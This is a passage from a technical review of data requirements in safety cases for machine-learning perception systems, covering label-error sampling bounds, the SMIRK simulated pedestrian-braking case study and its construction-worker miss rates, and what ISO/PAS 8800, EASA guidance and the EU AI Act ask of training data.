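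Stefani and colleagues therefore added Cramér's V, which corrects the chi-squared statistic for sample size. Three of the four inputs that failed on divergence were rated less severely on V. But the published values of V look about ten times too small, so the divergence seems the safer guide. For small differences, V should be roughly √(2D), where D is the divergence. The distance between the aircraft has a divergence of 0.024, so its V should be about 0.22, but they report 0.021.

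Both measures depend on the target. EASA sets no numerical thresholds, so Stefani and colleagues proposed their own. They based the targets on expert judgement because they had no suitable operational data. A poor score could therefore mean that either the data or the target is wrong. The simulations had been run for other purposes, so a poor score does not imply that the original experiments were flawed.

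### Checking accuracy

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources of evidence for accuracy. A team can examine the labelling process, which might, for example, require three people to agree on each label in satellite pictures of bush fires. Experts can check a sample. The team can also use several sensors or locations, so that a fault in one does not affect all the data. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues combine training for labellers with a check of randomly chosen boxes.

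A random check gives a numerical bound on the error rate, even if it finds no errors. Let *p* be the true share of wrong labels. The probability of finding none in a random sample of *n* labels is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

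If a team checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the rule of three lets it be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a set of 200,000 labels, that could still mean about 2,000 errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the team would have to check 3,000 labels and find no errors.

The bound covers the data set as a whole and may be far too low for part of it. If 2% of the labels come from night-time pictures, a sample of 300 will include about six. If all six are correct, the upper bound on the error rate at night is still 39%. This figure comes from the exact equation because the approximation is poor for such small samples. The rule also holds only if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only two-thirds of them, the bound rises from 1% to 1.5%.

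Sampling existing labels has a more basic limitation, which is that it cannot find a pedestrian whom nobody labelled. To find missing labels, reviewers have to sample whole pictures and search them. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, show how much this matters. They relabelled four widely used public data sets, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. Experts then searched 500 or 600 pictures from each set for objects without labels:

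| Data set | Visible objects missing from the original labels | Missing after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The KITTI figure is high partly because the experts counted objects in regions that the original labellers had deliberately ignored. Many of the missing objects were also small. Relabelling found 22,710 missing objects, but only 961 were at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for 80% of labellers to agree on. Whether the small ones matter depends on the safety requirement. A stop sign 80 metres away may be only 8 pixels wide in the car's camera, so the team building the stop-sign detector could not ignore small objects.

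Labels with the wrong class were much rarer, making up between 0.1% and 2.6% of the original labels. An audit that checked only the class of each box would therefore have missed most of the errors. Penquitt and colleagues also found that, in some data sets, people tended to accept a class that somebody had already proposed, so it is safer for auditors to label a picture before they see the existing labels.

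When Penquitt and colleagues corrected the labels, the detectors' scores changed but their ranking stayed largely the same. This is reassuring for a researcher comparing detectors. A safety case, however, depends on whether one detector reaches a fixed threshold, such as a mean average precision of 0.90, so faulty labels could change whether it passes.

#### Automated checks

Software can look for label errors by flagging disagreements between the labels and a trained detector's output. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, tested such methods on the pedestrians in KITTI. They first built a carefully corrected set of labels and found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. The automated methods found hundreds of these errors with little human effort, but even the best methods missed up to 66% of them. Such methods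 are therefore useful for finding errors to fix, but a short list of flagged labels is weak evidence that few errors remain. Estimating the number of errors still requires checking a random sample.

Corrections also need checking, because Penquitt and colleagues found that faster, less reliable answers could introduce more errors than they removed. When 11 people each answered whether a box contained a pedestrian, they spent a total of 38 seconds per box, compared with 125 seconds for the most thorough procedure.

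*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) describes a way to turn such checks into evidence for a safety case. Its tool, pyAC, uses notebooks that combine code, results and written conclusions. In the paper's example, a program flags traffic-sign labels that may be wrong, and a person reviews and corrects them. The notebook records the data version, which matters because results for last month's labels do not support a claim about labels that have since changed. The paper demonstrates the tool on one example and does not measure whether it leads to better data.

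#### When experts disagree

Some labels require judgements on which experts differ. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied photographs of the retina from people screened for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication. A majority vote of their original grades would have missed 11.9% of the cases they finally judged moderate or worse.

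A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the graders make. Some disagreements came from dust on the lens, which can look like a sign of disease, and from tiny swellings in blood vessels that graders had overlooked. The discussions also exposed vague boundaries between grades, which the specialists then defined more precisely. A team that finds such vague boundaries should revise its accuracy requirement as well as the labels.

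The 30% fall in errors that Hawkins and colleagues report from this study came from changing the labels used to score the model, not from improving the model. But better labels do not always raise the score. For moderate or worse disease, Krause and colleagues' original model had an AUC of 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the adjudicated grades. Their final model had 0.986 against both. The effect on a particular model is hard to predict, so a team should decide how to settle disagreements between graders before it sees any test results.

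Adjudication takes a lot of specialists' time, but a team does not need to use it for every label. Krause and colleagues adjudicated their test photographs and only 3,737 other images, which they used to choose the model's settings. Those other images equalled about 0.2% of the number used for training.

### When a justification becomes an excuse

Nearly every check will reveal some shortfall that the team has to justify. The usual reason is cost, which explains why the data are missing, but a reviewer also needs to know why the system will be safe without them.

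Hawkins and colleagues discuss JAAD, a public data set for studying pedestrians, which has extensive labels and a wide range of poses but few types of crossing. Collecting more video would be expensive, but a team using JAAD may still have to argue that its crossings are relevant to the places where the car will drive. This is easy to argue if the car will operate only in a district whose crossings all resemble those in JAAD. If the district also has tram crossings, the cost of filming them does not justify leaving them out of the data.

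One way to recognise an excuse is to check whether it would work equally well for a different gap. "Collection was too expensive" could excuse a lack of children, heavy rain or night-time scenes, so it is unrelated to the risk from any of them. A good justification is specific to the gap. If the data lack children running in front of fast cars, the team might cite closed-track tests with a moving dummy, along with evidence that the detector responds to the dummy much as it does to real children.

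The validation results should list the empty cells as well as the percentage covered, because it matters which cells are empty. Suppose 2,408 cells in the road-sign grid are empty, which leaves 86% of the grid covered. If they are scattered, the team can point to similar cells that contain pictures. For example, it may have no picture of a 40 mph sign that is 50% hidden in early-morning light rain, but have pictures of the same sign 40% and 60% hidden in those conditions. It can also test this reasoning by removing some filled cells from the training data and checking whether the model still handles them. But the grid also has exactly 2,408 cells for heavy snow. If those are the empty ones, coverage is still 86%, and the team has no pictures of a condition that could cause the detector to fail.

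A team can also hide a shortfall by changing the measure. Merging the eight levels of occlusion into two would shrink the grid to 4,214 cells and fill many gaps without adding any pictures. Stefani and colleagues guard against this by fixing the number of bins in advance and refusing to adjust it to reach full coverage. It makes sense to treat error limits and sample sizes the same way.

### Separate requirements for the verification data

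Paterson and colleagues exempt verification data from the balance and completeness requirements. A team that follows their advice therefore needs separate requirements for each of the three data sets for the satisfaction claim to hold for all of them.

The 2021 guidance does not release verification data from completeness altogether. Hawkins and colleagues want the verification evidence to demonstrate coverage of the relevant dimensions of variation and their combinations. For the stop-sign detector, the separate requirements might look like this, with invented figures:

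| Kind | Development data | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | UK signs; simulated weather allowed after comparison with real pictures | Same as development | UK signs in scenes that could realistically occur |
| Completeness | At least 20 pictures in every viable cell | Every pair of levels | Every level of every feature, and a list of difficult combinations |
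| Accuracy | At most 2% of labels wrong | At most 1% wrong | Two independent labellers, with adjudication |
| Balance | Equal numbers of stop signs at each level of fog | Frequencies expected in operation | At least 300 separate stop signs in each difficult condition |

The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three, which applies to missed signs as well as wrong labels. If the detector finds all 300 signs in a random sample from one condition, its miss rate in that condition is probably below 1%. The sample must contain 300 different signs, because 300 frames of one sign would be much weaker evidence.

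Results from an unbalanced verification set need careful reporting. Suppose 60% of the pictures show fog, compared with 2% in operation, and the detector misses 10% of signs in fog and 1% elsewhere. It will miss 6.4% of the signs in the verification set, but only about 1.2% in operation. To calculate the second figure, the team needs to know how common each condition is in operation and how often the detector misses signs in that condition. It would therefore be unwise to omit any level, even if the verification data do not cover every combination.

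Separate requirements also affect who may see the evidence, because developers must not learn what the verification data contain. Developers could learn from a shared generation log, or a list of filled and empty cells, that the verification set contains many half-hidden signs in fog and no signs in snow, and then concentrate on fog. The verification team should therefore keep its own log and validation results, and show them to the safety reviewer but not to the people who train the model.

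## A worked case of pedestrian emergency braking

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers wrote a complete AMLAS safety case for it and published the code, data and test results, so an outsider can follow the data argument from the requirements down to counts of missed pedestrians. They adapted most of their requirements from those Gauerhof and colleagues wrote for a self-driving car approaching a British pedestrian crossing.

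### Pedestrian crossings and a public data set

Gauerhof and colleagues start from the requirement that the car stop if a pedestrian is crossing. From 50 metres away, the detector must find everyone on the crossing or within a metre of it, detect each person in at least four of every five frames, and place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position. They derive the 50 metres by assuming that the car travels at 60 km/h and slows by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road. Braking at that rate takes about 25 metres, so the remaining distance gives the car about 1.5 seconds to react, although they do not explain the figure that way.

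They then checked the public data set JAAD against their 14 data requirements and judged only two clearly satisfied, those on image format and camera position. The videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so they contain no pelican crossings, a common British type with traffic lights. Nobody in them runs or carries an umbrella. There is no fog, although the ODD includes it, and most of the pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

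Even the pass on the image format requirement is doubtful. Gauerhof and colleagues wrote the requirement because lenses differ in distortion and colour errors, but they compared only the cameras' resolution. They mention elsewhere that the JAAD videos came from consumer cameras.

They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The rate was 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, who are usually the farthest away. They concluded that JAAD was insufficient for their scenario, though such data could help a team refine its requirements.

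### How SMIRK works

SMIRK's developers generated their own data because public data was unsuitable. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-year project, which involved several Swedish companies, as the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case covers only the problems that ML introduces and assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the main car safety standard for malfunctioning electronics.

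SMIRK decides whether to brake in four steps:

1. A radar tracks an object ahead. If the car is due to hit it within four seconds, SMIRK continues to the next step.
2. A neural network, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. A second network, the out-of-distribution filter, rejects the detected object if it looks too unlike the training data.
4. If the object passes the filter and a few common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, the car brakes as hard as it can.

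The filter is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. The team rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but reasoned that the driver could still brake in that case, whereas no driver could counteract a sudden false stop. The filter compresses an image of the object, rebuilds it and measures the error. Because it learned only from the training images, it should rebuild unfamiliar objects with larger errors. Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently, whatever later images show.

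Borg and colleagues deliberately kept the ODD small. SMIRK works on single-lane rural roads with clear markings, among open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The main performance limits are:

- The system finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
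- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive images, it misses a pedestrian no more than once.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

Under the robustness requirements, SMIRK must also recognise upright pedestrians within 50 metres, whatever their pose, size or appearance. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues confirmed in tests that SMIRK could reach it, which is evidence that the figure is achievable but not that it is safe.

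### The 20 data requirements

The data requirements follow the four usual kinds:

| Kind | What the data must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Relevance (7) | Images show a road from a vehicle; image format matches the car's sensors; camera position matches the car's; surroundings match the ODD; no image has more than one pedestrian; pedestrians are of types found in the ODD; other objects are of types found in the ODD |
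| Completeness (7) | All environmental factors in the ODD; all types of pedestrian in the ODD; speeds from standing still to 15 km/h; all viewing angles; distances from 10 to 100 metres; different levels of occlusion; effects of identified system failures |
| Balance (3) | Fair representation by gender; fair representation by age; both positive and negative examples |
| Accuracy (3) | Each box contains the whole pedestrian; no box is more than 10% too large; every pedestrian has a correct label |

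Borg and colleagues deliberately replaced the word "sufficient", which Gauerhof and colleagues had used in all their completeness requirements. They wrote "all types of pedestrian" instead, which is easier to check if somebody lists the types. The team took its list from the simulator's catalogue of objects rather than from observing traffic. The catalogue has men and women in casual, business casual and business clothes, one boy and one male construction worker, but no girls or female construction workers. Using the catalogue is a reasonable way to define the population for a system that runs only in the simulator, but a team building a real car would have to define the population again.

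The balance requirements are still vague. They require each relevant class and feature to be represented in a way that "ensures AI fairness", but don't specify any proportions.

### An inspection as the justification report

For the justification report, Borg and colleagues used a Fagan inspection, a formal document review method from the 1970s. The lead authors explained the data specification to the reviewers, gave them a checklist and assigned each a perspective that suited their expertise. The reviewers searched for problems separately for two weeks, then met to compare their findings. The authors then revised the document, and the reviewers who had found problems checked the corrections. The team also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained.

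A similar inspection of the system requirements revealed gaps, so the team added the requirements on pedestrians' size and appearance. But all the reviewers came from organisations in the project. The article describes the procedure but doesn't report how many problems the reviewers found in the data requirements. Its reasons for individual requirements are short, and are often just that the team adapted them from Gauerhof and colleagues.

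A traceability matrix connects 19 of the 20 data requirements to 12 ML requirements. It omits the requirement for positive and negative examples. Borg and colleagues say they included that requirement in their list mainly to match the earlier work and to pre-empt questions from safety assessors. In their view, an object detector usually gets negative examples anyway, since every part of an image that doesn't contain a pedestrian is one.

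The omission mattered because the team found, when experimenting with its development data, that the detector needed images of cylinders to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes. That finding is a much better reason for the requirement than pre-empting questions, and it would have justified linking the requirement to the limit on false positives.

The matrix links the 7% limit on missed pedestrians to just one data requirement, that the data include all types of pedestrian. It marks the limit on repeated misses as unrelated to the data. This seems wrong, because if the training data lack a type of pedestrian, the model could fail to detect pedestrians of that type in image after image.

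### Generating and dividing the data

The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of the eight pedestrian figures, or 4,928 in all. In 560 of the 616, the figure crossed the road from either side, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it walked or ran along the road, towards the car or away from it. Five simple shapes crossed the road in another 100 scenarios. The car stood still throughout while its camera took ten images a second.

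Borg and colleagues then divided the figures and shapes among the three data sets:

| Data set | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

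The team put each pedestrian figure in only one of the three data sets, because the simulated images vary so little that reusing a figure from training would have made the test too easy. As a result, the development data contain neither a child nor a construction worker. The three sets together meet the requirement to include all types of pedestrian, but the development set, from which the model learned, does not.

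The catalogue had only one child and one worker, so the team could not train on both types and also test on unfamiliar examples of them. It could have created more figures, for example by recolouring their clothes. Failing that, it could have written a narrower completeness requirement for the development data and argued that the detector would generalise to the other types. Instead, the team claimed in the safety case that the data meet the original requirement.

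### Checking the data

Code reviews and a manual check of sample images supported the claims about relevance. The simulator identifies which pixels belong to each pedestrian, so the labels needed no human judgement. Automated tests checked properties such as image size, and plots showed the spread of distances and positions.

These checks left at least two completeness requirements without adequate support. The data must include pedestrians who are standing still, but the slowest scripted speed is 1 metre per second. Borg and colleagues' evidence on pace is a plot of the boxes' dimensions, which suggests varied arm and leg movements but cannot show that anyone stood still. This gap may do little harm to a detector that examines single images, since a slow walker can look much like someone standing. The data must also include the effects of system failures, and Borg and colleagues report no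 examples of these.

To check balance, they compared the data with Swedish statistics on collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. The last column below follows from the division of the figures:

| Group | Population | Accidents | Deadly accidents | All SMIRK data | Development data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 0–19 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | 67% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | 33% |

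Borg and colleagues say they aimed for the pattern of deadly accidents, with extra women to reduce possible gender bias. Using each of the eight figures equally often also produces exactly these shares. If the team had aimed for the pattern of all accidents, it would have needed about twice as many children. The choice of pattern matters less than the team's use of combined data for the comparison, because a check on the combined data cannot reveal that one of the three sets has no children.

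### Test results

Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the model ran the verification tests, on 208,884 images. They tested the detector alone and with the filter:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
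| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the tests | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. Without the filter, the detector produced too many false positives. The filter rejected every simple shape, but it increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the test tables allow up to 3%. Borg and colleagues declare the requirement satisfied at 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

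Some of the false positives were pedestrians. The tests count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the area they cover together. In one example, the detector found a pedestrian, but the detection counted as false because the true box was much larger than the predicted one, probably due to a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm. Braking would still have been right. Perfectly accurate labels can therefore give a misleading score. The team also found that newcomers had trouble understanding how a detected pedestrian could be a false positive.

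The team also tested the whole system in 25 driving scenarios with pedestrians, which covered every pair of the chosen conditions. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the moving car.

### The construction worker

Borg and colleagues also report results for men, women and children separately. The verification data contain only one figure of each kind, and the only man is the construction worker. Over all distances, the misses were:

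| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |

On its own, the detector recognised the worker better than it did either of the others, although its training data included no workers. The filter then rejected the worker in more than 2,500 images, probably because the worker's clothes looked unlike anything in the development data, which is what the filter is supposed to detect.

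Borg and colleagues do not give the worker's miss rate within 50 metres, where the 7% limit applies, but their figures allow a close estimate:

1. With the filter, SMIRK missed 2,927 pedestrians within 50 metres. One table gives 2,972, but that is the count for 80 metres, apparently copied into the wrong row. Two other tables give 2,927.
2. Of these, 249 were images of the child, which leaves 2,678.
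3. At most 87 were images of the woman, because SMIRK missed her only 87 times at any distance. At least 2,591 were therefore images of the worker, and the total for all distances limits the number to 2,600.
4. The worker followed the same scenarios as the other two figures, so he should account for about a third of the 92,000 images within 50 metres, or roughly 30,700.
5. The miss rate is therefore about 2,600 ÷ 30,700, or 8.5%. If the calculation leaves out images with no pedestrian in them, the rate is about 9%.

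The estimate is above the 7% limit either way. It would fall to 7% only if about 37,000 of the images were of the worker, which is unlikely because the team divided the scenarios so evenly. The rates are 0.8% for the child and at most 0.3% for the woman, and the average of the three is the 3.2% that Borg and colleagues report. The images are public on AI Sweden's *SMIRK Dataset* page, so anyone could rerun the test and replace the estimate with an exact count.

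Some of the published numbers disagree elsewhere, but not in ways that affect this result. For example, one table gives 4,174 misses for the child and another gives 4,329. The second must be right, because it equals the sum of the misses within 80 metres and beyond. The increases in misses for the three figures also add up to 2,762, the increase for the whole verification set. All of these extra misses were within 50 metres.

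Whether SMIRK breaks its requirements is less clear. It meets the 7% limit, which applies to pedestrians as a whole. Within 80 metres, it also detects the worker in about 95% of images, which satisfies the 93% minimum. But under the robustness requirement, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. Its miss rate for the worker is ten times its miss rate for the child, which is strong evidence that it does not meet this requirement.

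The team examined children more closely, calling them "the most troublesome slice of data", and showed that SMIRK met the limits for them. Children accounted for the most misses overall, but 4,035 of their 4,329 misses were more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. Within 50 metres, SMIRK had much more trouble with the worker than with children. Labelling his results "male pedestrians" probably made this harder to notice.

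The image results may also understate the danger. Because SMIRK permanently ignores any object that the filter has rejected, one rejection at 40 metres could prevent it from braking for a worker. However, SMIRK braked correctly in all four driving scenarios with the worker, and in four more with slightly altered speeds and distances. These eight successes are reassuring, but if the filter caused a failure in one worker scenario out of 12, eight successes in a row would still happen about half the time. The image tests only approximate the moments before a collision, because the car was standing still.

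Training the filter on the worker would probably have solved this particular problem, but the team would then have had no unfamiliar worker for verification. Dividing the figures between datasets left a gap in the development data, but it also let the team see the effect of that gap in the verification data. The internal test data could not show this effect. On the two adults in ordinary clothes in that data, the filter raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193.

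A limit for each type of pedestrian, in addition to the average, would have made the problem hard to overlook. It would also be sensible to include construction workers as a group in a real car's requirements. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that tests cars, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may hide them from automated braking systems. Those systems may fail for different reasons from SMIRK's filter, but construction workers are at risk in both cases.

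### Negative examples in a simulator

Borg and colleagues leave open how to specify negative examples when the data come from a simulator. A camera on a real country road records dogs, bins, signposts and shadows even if nobody specified them. The simulator shows only what a script puts in the scene, and little besides the clouds changes between scenes.

SMIRK's development data contain few images without pedestrians. About 1.75% of all images are empty scenes and 0.23% show a cylinder. Training on cylinders helped, but the detector alone still mistook cones, spheres and pyramids for pedestrians. The requirement for "both positive and negative examples" did not specify how many objects to include or which ones, so a single picture of a cylinder would have satisfied it.

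A better requirement could start from the hazard of ghost braking. The team could list the objects a radar might report on a rural road, including animals and traffic cones, and require pictures of each. It could then add new kinds of object until the detector was at least as accurate on unfamiliar kinds as on familiar ones. This would still cover only objects somebody had thought to model, so a team developing a real car would need some recordings from real roads to find the rest.

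### A driverless train

*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes a German project's safety case for a system that detects obstacles in front of a driverless regional train. The project organised its argument differently, starting from a list of 22 known concerns about AI, including inaccurate labels, insufficient data representation and inappropriate data splitting. For each relevant concern, engineers set specific goals, decide what evidence would be good enough, and try to show that they have dealt with the concern.

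Zeller and Schnitzer write that even SMIRK's very restricted ODD led to a huge safety argument, and that it is unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough. The results for the construction worker support that doubt. The concern about data splitting might have prompted SMIRK's reviewers to ask which pedestrians were missing from the development data. But a team could also have dismissed it by pointing out, correctly, that no figure appears in two sets, which is a real strength of the division. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that such lists may be incomplete and that deciding what evidence is good enough takes expert judgement.

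They also acknowledge that they found no adequate way to demonstrate that their project had dealt with the gap between synthetic and real data, or with unreliable performance in unusual cases. SMIRK's safety case avoids the first problem because the system runs only in simulation. The second problem is more serious for the train than for SMIRK, whose developers rely on a human driver to brake when the system misses a pedestrian.

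## What standards and regulators ask about data requirements

A rule about data can require developers to use data with certain qualities, and it can also require them to justify the choice of those qualities. These requirements correspond to the satisfaction and sufficiency claims in AMLAS, respectively. Most standards and laws concentrate on the qualities themselves. The road-vehicle specification ISO/PAS 8800 and Europe's aviation guidance come closest to requiring developers to justify their choice.

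### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. Hawkins (2025) sets out the specification's main obligations in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* and applies them to the stop-sign detector.

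Developers must analyse their datasets for insufficiencies that could lead to a violation of an AI safety requirement, and find the root causes. The dataset requirements must "address the dataset insufficiencies" and specify countermeasures. Developers must also be able to trace each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirements.

This is just short of a duty to justify the dataset requirements. For the AI safety requirements, "a justification shall be provided" that they are reasonable, and developers must also justify their choice of AI methods. Hawkins lists no matching sentence for dataset requirements, and no justification report among the documents that developers must produce. But a good safety analysis would contain much of what such a report needs, since it connects each requirement to a fault in the data and to the harm the fault could cause. The report would still need an argument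 that the analysis had found all the important faults.

Abbaspour and colleagues describe the dataset life cycle that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends. Developers write requirements, then design, build, verify and validate the dataset, and maintain it while the vehicle is in use. Verification confirms that the data meet their stated requirements, and validation confirms that they suit their intended use. AMLAS uses "data validation" for what ISO/PAS 8800 calls verification. Validation in ISO/PAS 8800 is closer to the sufficiency claim, but it tests a finished dataset, whereas a team can argue for its requirements before collecting any data.

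The safety analysis can begin much earlier. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods:

- **Hazard and operability study (HAZOP):** Reviewers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data and ask what each deviation could cause.
- **Fault tree analysis:** Engineers start from a hazard and work back to possible causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples.
- **Failure mode and effects analysis:** They start from a possible failure, such as a labelling error, and work forward to its effects.
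- **System-theoretic process analysis:** They look for unsafe interactions between parts of the system, including the training process.

For the stop-sign detector, the HAZOP guideword "no" might suggest that the pictures show no snow, "less" that they show too few distant signs, and "wrong" that the boxes are too large. The detector's five data requirements overlook all three problems. HAZOP could have improved them with little effort, although the guidewords help only if a participant thinks of the specific problem, such as missing snow.

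Hawkins's example does not show this step. Hawkins derives the data requirements directly from the two ML safety requirements and groups them under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. A footnote improves the requirement for representative images by mentioning the type of camera and its position on the vehicle. But snow is still missing from the weather conditions, and the section on data includes no check for such gaps, though Hawkins says the example leaves out some of the specification's requirements.

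Reviewing the wording of a requirement does not replace this analysis. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a review of whether each requirement is clear, feasible, verifiable and traceable to higher-level safety requirements. Their example of a proper requirement is that the real-world test set shall include at least 2,200 frames. Anyone can count the frames, but tracing the number to a safety requirement does not explain why 2,200 are enough.

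A series of full international standards is due to replace ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO marked for revision on 10 February 2026 (ISO, 2024). The first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, will define terms and concepts. ISO registered it as a new project on 7 October 2026. A second part will set general requirements and the safety life cycle, and ISO plans to put more detailed requirements for particular methods, such as machine learning, in later parts. Until those exist, the 2024 edition remains the published text.

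### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls its approach learning assurance, meaning the planned actions that give enough confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The fullest published account is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The paper is guidance, not law, so it uses "should" in its provisions for applicants.

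Applicants should write data quality requirements covering at least relevance, origin, annotation, format, accuracy, resolution, traceability, protection from corruption, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets. A separate objective is that "the applicant should validate each of the requirements captured". In aviation, validating a requirement means establishing that it is correct and complete, so this objective is very close to the sufficiency claim.

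EASA gives little detail about how to do this for data. It suggests that experts review the parameters of the ODD, their ranges and how they depend on each other. For a camera that looks for runways, the experts might check that the parameters include season as well as weather. This would catch missing conditions but would not determine how many pictures of each condition the team needs or how accurate the labels should be.

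EASA is stricter about requirements that do not trace to anything higher up, which it calls derived requirements. It says applicants should pass them to the people assessing the safety of the whole system and document evidence that they have been validated. Under this approach, safety engineers would have had to examine SMIRK's untraced requirement to include positive and negative examples, and they might well have connected it to ghost braking.

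Applicants may also give an ML component a narrower ODD than the whole system, so that it operates only in conditions where the model performs well enough. Suppose an aircraft has to land when visibility is one kilometre, but its camera-based detector needs at least three. The data requirements can then leave out visibility below three kilometres, provided that something else covers the range from one to three. A reviewer who saw only the data requirements could not tell whether the team had narrowed them for a good reason or because the model kept failing.

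EASA is still developing its rules on AI. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and the EU's AI Act. The first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026), and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. The proposal would require organisations to define the operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It would also prohibit certified systems from learning in service, so any retraining would become a controlled change and the team could review the data argument before releasing the new model. A second proposal will connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations.

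EASA (2026) published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that will describe a process for certifying and approving AI in safety-related aviation products. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, expected its first publication in 2026. They note that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods, and propose a step-by-step way to define an ODD, from which developers can derive data quality requirements. Their ODD for a collision-avoidance system was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task. The added detail gives reviewers more to check, but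 it does not show that the ODD's list of conditions is complete.

EASA's MLEAP research project offers a grid for choosing methods to assess the completeness and representativeness of data. These methods mainly support the satisfaction claim, because a team needs a description of the target domain before it can measure how well the data cover it.

### General data quality

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, whose first four parts appeared in 2024, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. Part 2 defines many data quality characteristics and ways to measure them. These characteristics include all four AMLAS kinds and others such as consistency, diversity and traceability. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but leaves the detailed methods and measures to the organisation.

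An organisation that uses the series therefore has to decide which characteristics matter, but may do so on commercial grounds. A retailer forecasting sales and a company building a pedestrian detector can use the same measure of completeness. The series would help the second company write precise requirements and check them, but the company would still need a hazard analysis to decide what the data should cover.

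### European Union law

Article 10 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems that developers train with data. The training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and "complete in view of the intended purpose". A provider therefore has to work out which people, places and conditions the purpose includes before judging whether a data set is complete. DeepMind's kidney model was intended for women as well as men, so a provider would have to check whether the mostly male data included enough women.

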